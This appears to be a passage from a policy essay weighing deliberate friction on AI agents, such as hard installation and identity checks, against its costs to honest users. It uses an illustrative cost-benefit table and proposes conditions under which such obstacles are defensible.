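All the figures in this example are invented except the hourly rate of $27. Suppose an agent stays hard to install for two years. Each month, 5,000 honest people lose two hours each, which costs $270,000 in total, and fifty small organisations give up on protective uses worth $1,000 each, which costs another $50,000. The difficulty prevents $600,000 of harm in each month that it works.

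| | Works for 3 months, burden lasts 2 years | Works for 2 years, burden lasts 2 years | Works for 3 months, burden lasts 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | $1.80 million | $14.40 million | $1.80 million |
| Honest users' time | $6.48 million | $6.48 million | $0.81 million |
| Protective uses forgone | $1.20 million | $1.20 million | $0.15 million |
| Net benefit | −$5.88 million | +$6.72 million | +$0.84 million |

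If the burden lasts two years, the obstacle has to work for about 13 months to break even. The three-month case is closer to what happened with OpenClaw, which novices could start in a browser after about twelve weeks. But the last column shows that even a short effect can be worthwhile if the burden ends when the effect does.

When the friction's costs and benefits last equally long, their duration doesn't affect whether it is worthwhile. The friction costs $64 per honest newcomer, so it has to prevent at least that much harm per newcomer. If it cuts harm by about 10%, as the rough estimate based on the pension and welfare studies suggested, misuse without it would have to cause at least $640 of harm per honest newcomer. Nobody has measured that harm.

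Some people will object to weighing harm to a stalker's victim against the evenings other people lose to setup. They can still use the test by giving harm to victims more weight. A small chance of a disaster could also make *H* very large, but only if friction reduces that chance, and friction does least to stop people determined enough to cause a disaster.

### When delay is worth having

A delay has lasting value if someone uses the time to make the harm less likely or less severe. Otherwise the same harm happens later, and the delay averts very little. Suppose 1,000 small organisations run software with a known flaw, and 100 of them fix it each month. If attackers get a suitable agent three months later, they find 700 vulnerable organisations instead of 1,000.

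Toner suggests using the time to warn operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models' defensive abilities into widely used software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Banks could use the time to learn to recognise payments that agents make for fraudsters.

Defenders need to know they have this time. Toner points out that forecasting a dangerous ability earlier also lengthens the buffer, because defenders can start work sooner. An AI company that delays a release can tell defenders what is coming and roughly when. When OpenClaw came out, nobody could have told a bank that it had twelve weeks to prepare. Toner's argument therefore supports planned delays to model releases much better than it supports difficult installation.

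Defenders also need to act before the delay ends. If a school takes a year to get funding for new software, a three-month delay doesn't help it much. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting access to AI gives defenders a few months at most, and that the American government has been slow to fund and coordinate defences. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive at once.

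### Other ways to prevent the same harm

Liability makes someone pay for the harm, but it puts the burden on the misuser only if victims can find that person and the person has money. Victims might instead sue a company that supplied the agent, which would give hosts a reason to prevent misuse. But Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which several companies each control part of an agent and none is clearly responsible for the whole. If the misuser altered a free program and ran it at home, there may be no company worth suing. Hosts might also respond to the threat of lawsuits by adding checks for everyone, which would bring friction back.

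Monitoring by providers takes no time from most honest customers and can catch someone who gets past the first check, but it reduces customers' privacy. Sunstein notes that filling in a form is sometimes better than having an institution gather the same information without asking. Providers also can't monitor someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

Hardening targets, for example by fixing software flaws, makes them more difficult to attack whichever agent the attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could take down major websites. Society responded with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Anyone could download free programs that found flaws automatically, and these became standard tools for defenders.

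But hardening is slow, and potential victims often have to pay for it. It also can't make people immune to harassment. A host that closes the harasser's account will usually help the victim more than a difficult installation would.

Hardening is usually the better long-term answer to software flaws, and a temporary obstacle makes the most sense as a way to gain time for it.

### Conditions for a defensible measure

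A deliberate obstacle needs a stated purpose, because otherwise nobody can estimate the harm it prevents or look for a less burdensome way to prevent it. Sunstein's proposed audits would require institutions to choose the least burdensome method that works and to show that its benefits justify the burden it imposes.

A deliberate obstacle needs a named maintainer. Somebody has to close loopholes, or the obstacle will soon stop working, and honest users need to know whom to complain to.

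Keeping agents hard to use on purpose is defensible only if someone measures the effects, including how many honest people it turns away. Frischmann and Benesch criticise companies for trying out friction without publishing the results. They describe a more careful approach in Pennsylvania, where the state's handbook recommends considering speed bumps for speeding only if the fastest 15% of drivers exceed the limit by more than 10 miles per hour. The state also expects an evaluation afterwards. Jordan and colleagues suggest a further safeguard against wishful thinking by measuring whether agents can get through government websites without judging whether they should, since some barriers exist for good security reasons.

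Someone independent should check the measurements, because a company that profits from sludge has little reason to look for it. *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits* (Mills, 2024) proposes audits as a tool for regulators concerned about designs that mislead or obstruct customers.

Deliberate friction needs an exemption route for people it would otherwise shut out. American free speech law has a similar requirement. Limits on the time, place or manner of speech must be narrowly tailored and leave people ample other ways to communicate, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Time, Place and Manner Restrictions*. With agents, the exemption route must also be harder for misusers to use than for the people it is meant to help.

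Finally, the measure needs *an expiry date*, because the burden can outlast the benefit. The maintainer could renew it by showing that it still works. This is a stricter version of the periodic "lookback" that Sunstein recommends for existing paperwork.

### A missing installer and an identity check

| Condition | Leaving an installer unwritten | Identity check for advanced hacking help |
|---|---|---|
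| Stated purpose | Usually none | To keep this help from attackers |
| Named maintainer | None, since anyone can write an installer | The model's provider |
| Measured effects | None | Some tests of what models refuse, but not of harm averted |
| Exemption route | Paid help, which misusers can also buy | Incomplete, since some honest people can't qualify |
| Expiry date | None for the burden, though the benefit may end at any time | Should depend on when open-weight models catch up |

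In May 2026, MajorGeeks' *OpenClaw 2026.5.7* still described the agent as "not a casual one-click Windows app". People who followed OpenClaw's own instructions faced some difficulty, but anyone put off by it could have used Kimi Claw, an easier version that had been available for almost three months.

Volunteers like OpenClaw's developers can decline to do more unpaid work, such as writing a better installer, without having to justify it as a safety measure. But a developer who has finished an installer and holds it back to prevent misuse is deliberately imposing a burden and should meet the conditions. The developer could announce a purpose and an end date, but couldn't stop someone else from releasing an installer the next day.

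An identity check for hacking help is easier to defend, partly because few honest people need that help, so the total burden is small. Providers could strengthen the case by publishing how many applicants they reject, how many rejections they reverse, and how much misuse they find among verified and unverified customers. They should also review the check at least every six or seven months, which is roughly how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones at hacking.

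The same check is much harder to justify if everyone who wants an agent must pass it. If each of Muse's ten million users spent ten minutes proving their identity, they would lose about 1.7 million hours, worth $45 million at $27 an hour. The check would also exclude people without suitable documents and might create a collection of identity records worth stealing. A misuser could still avoid it by installing OpenClaw instead. A host could prevent most of this harm to users by asking for identification only when a customer wants the agent to do something unusually risky, such as writing to thousands of strangers.
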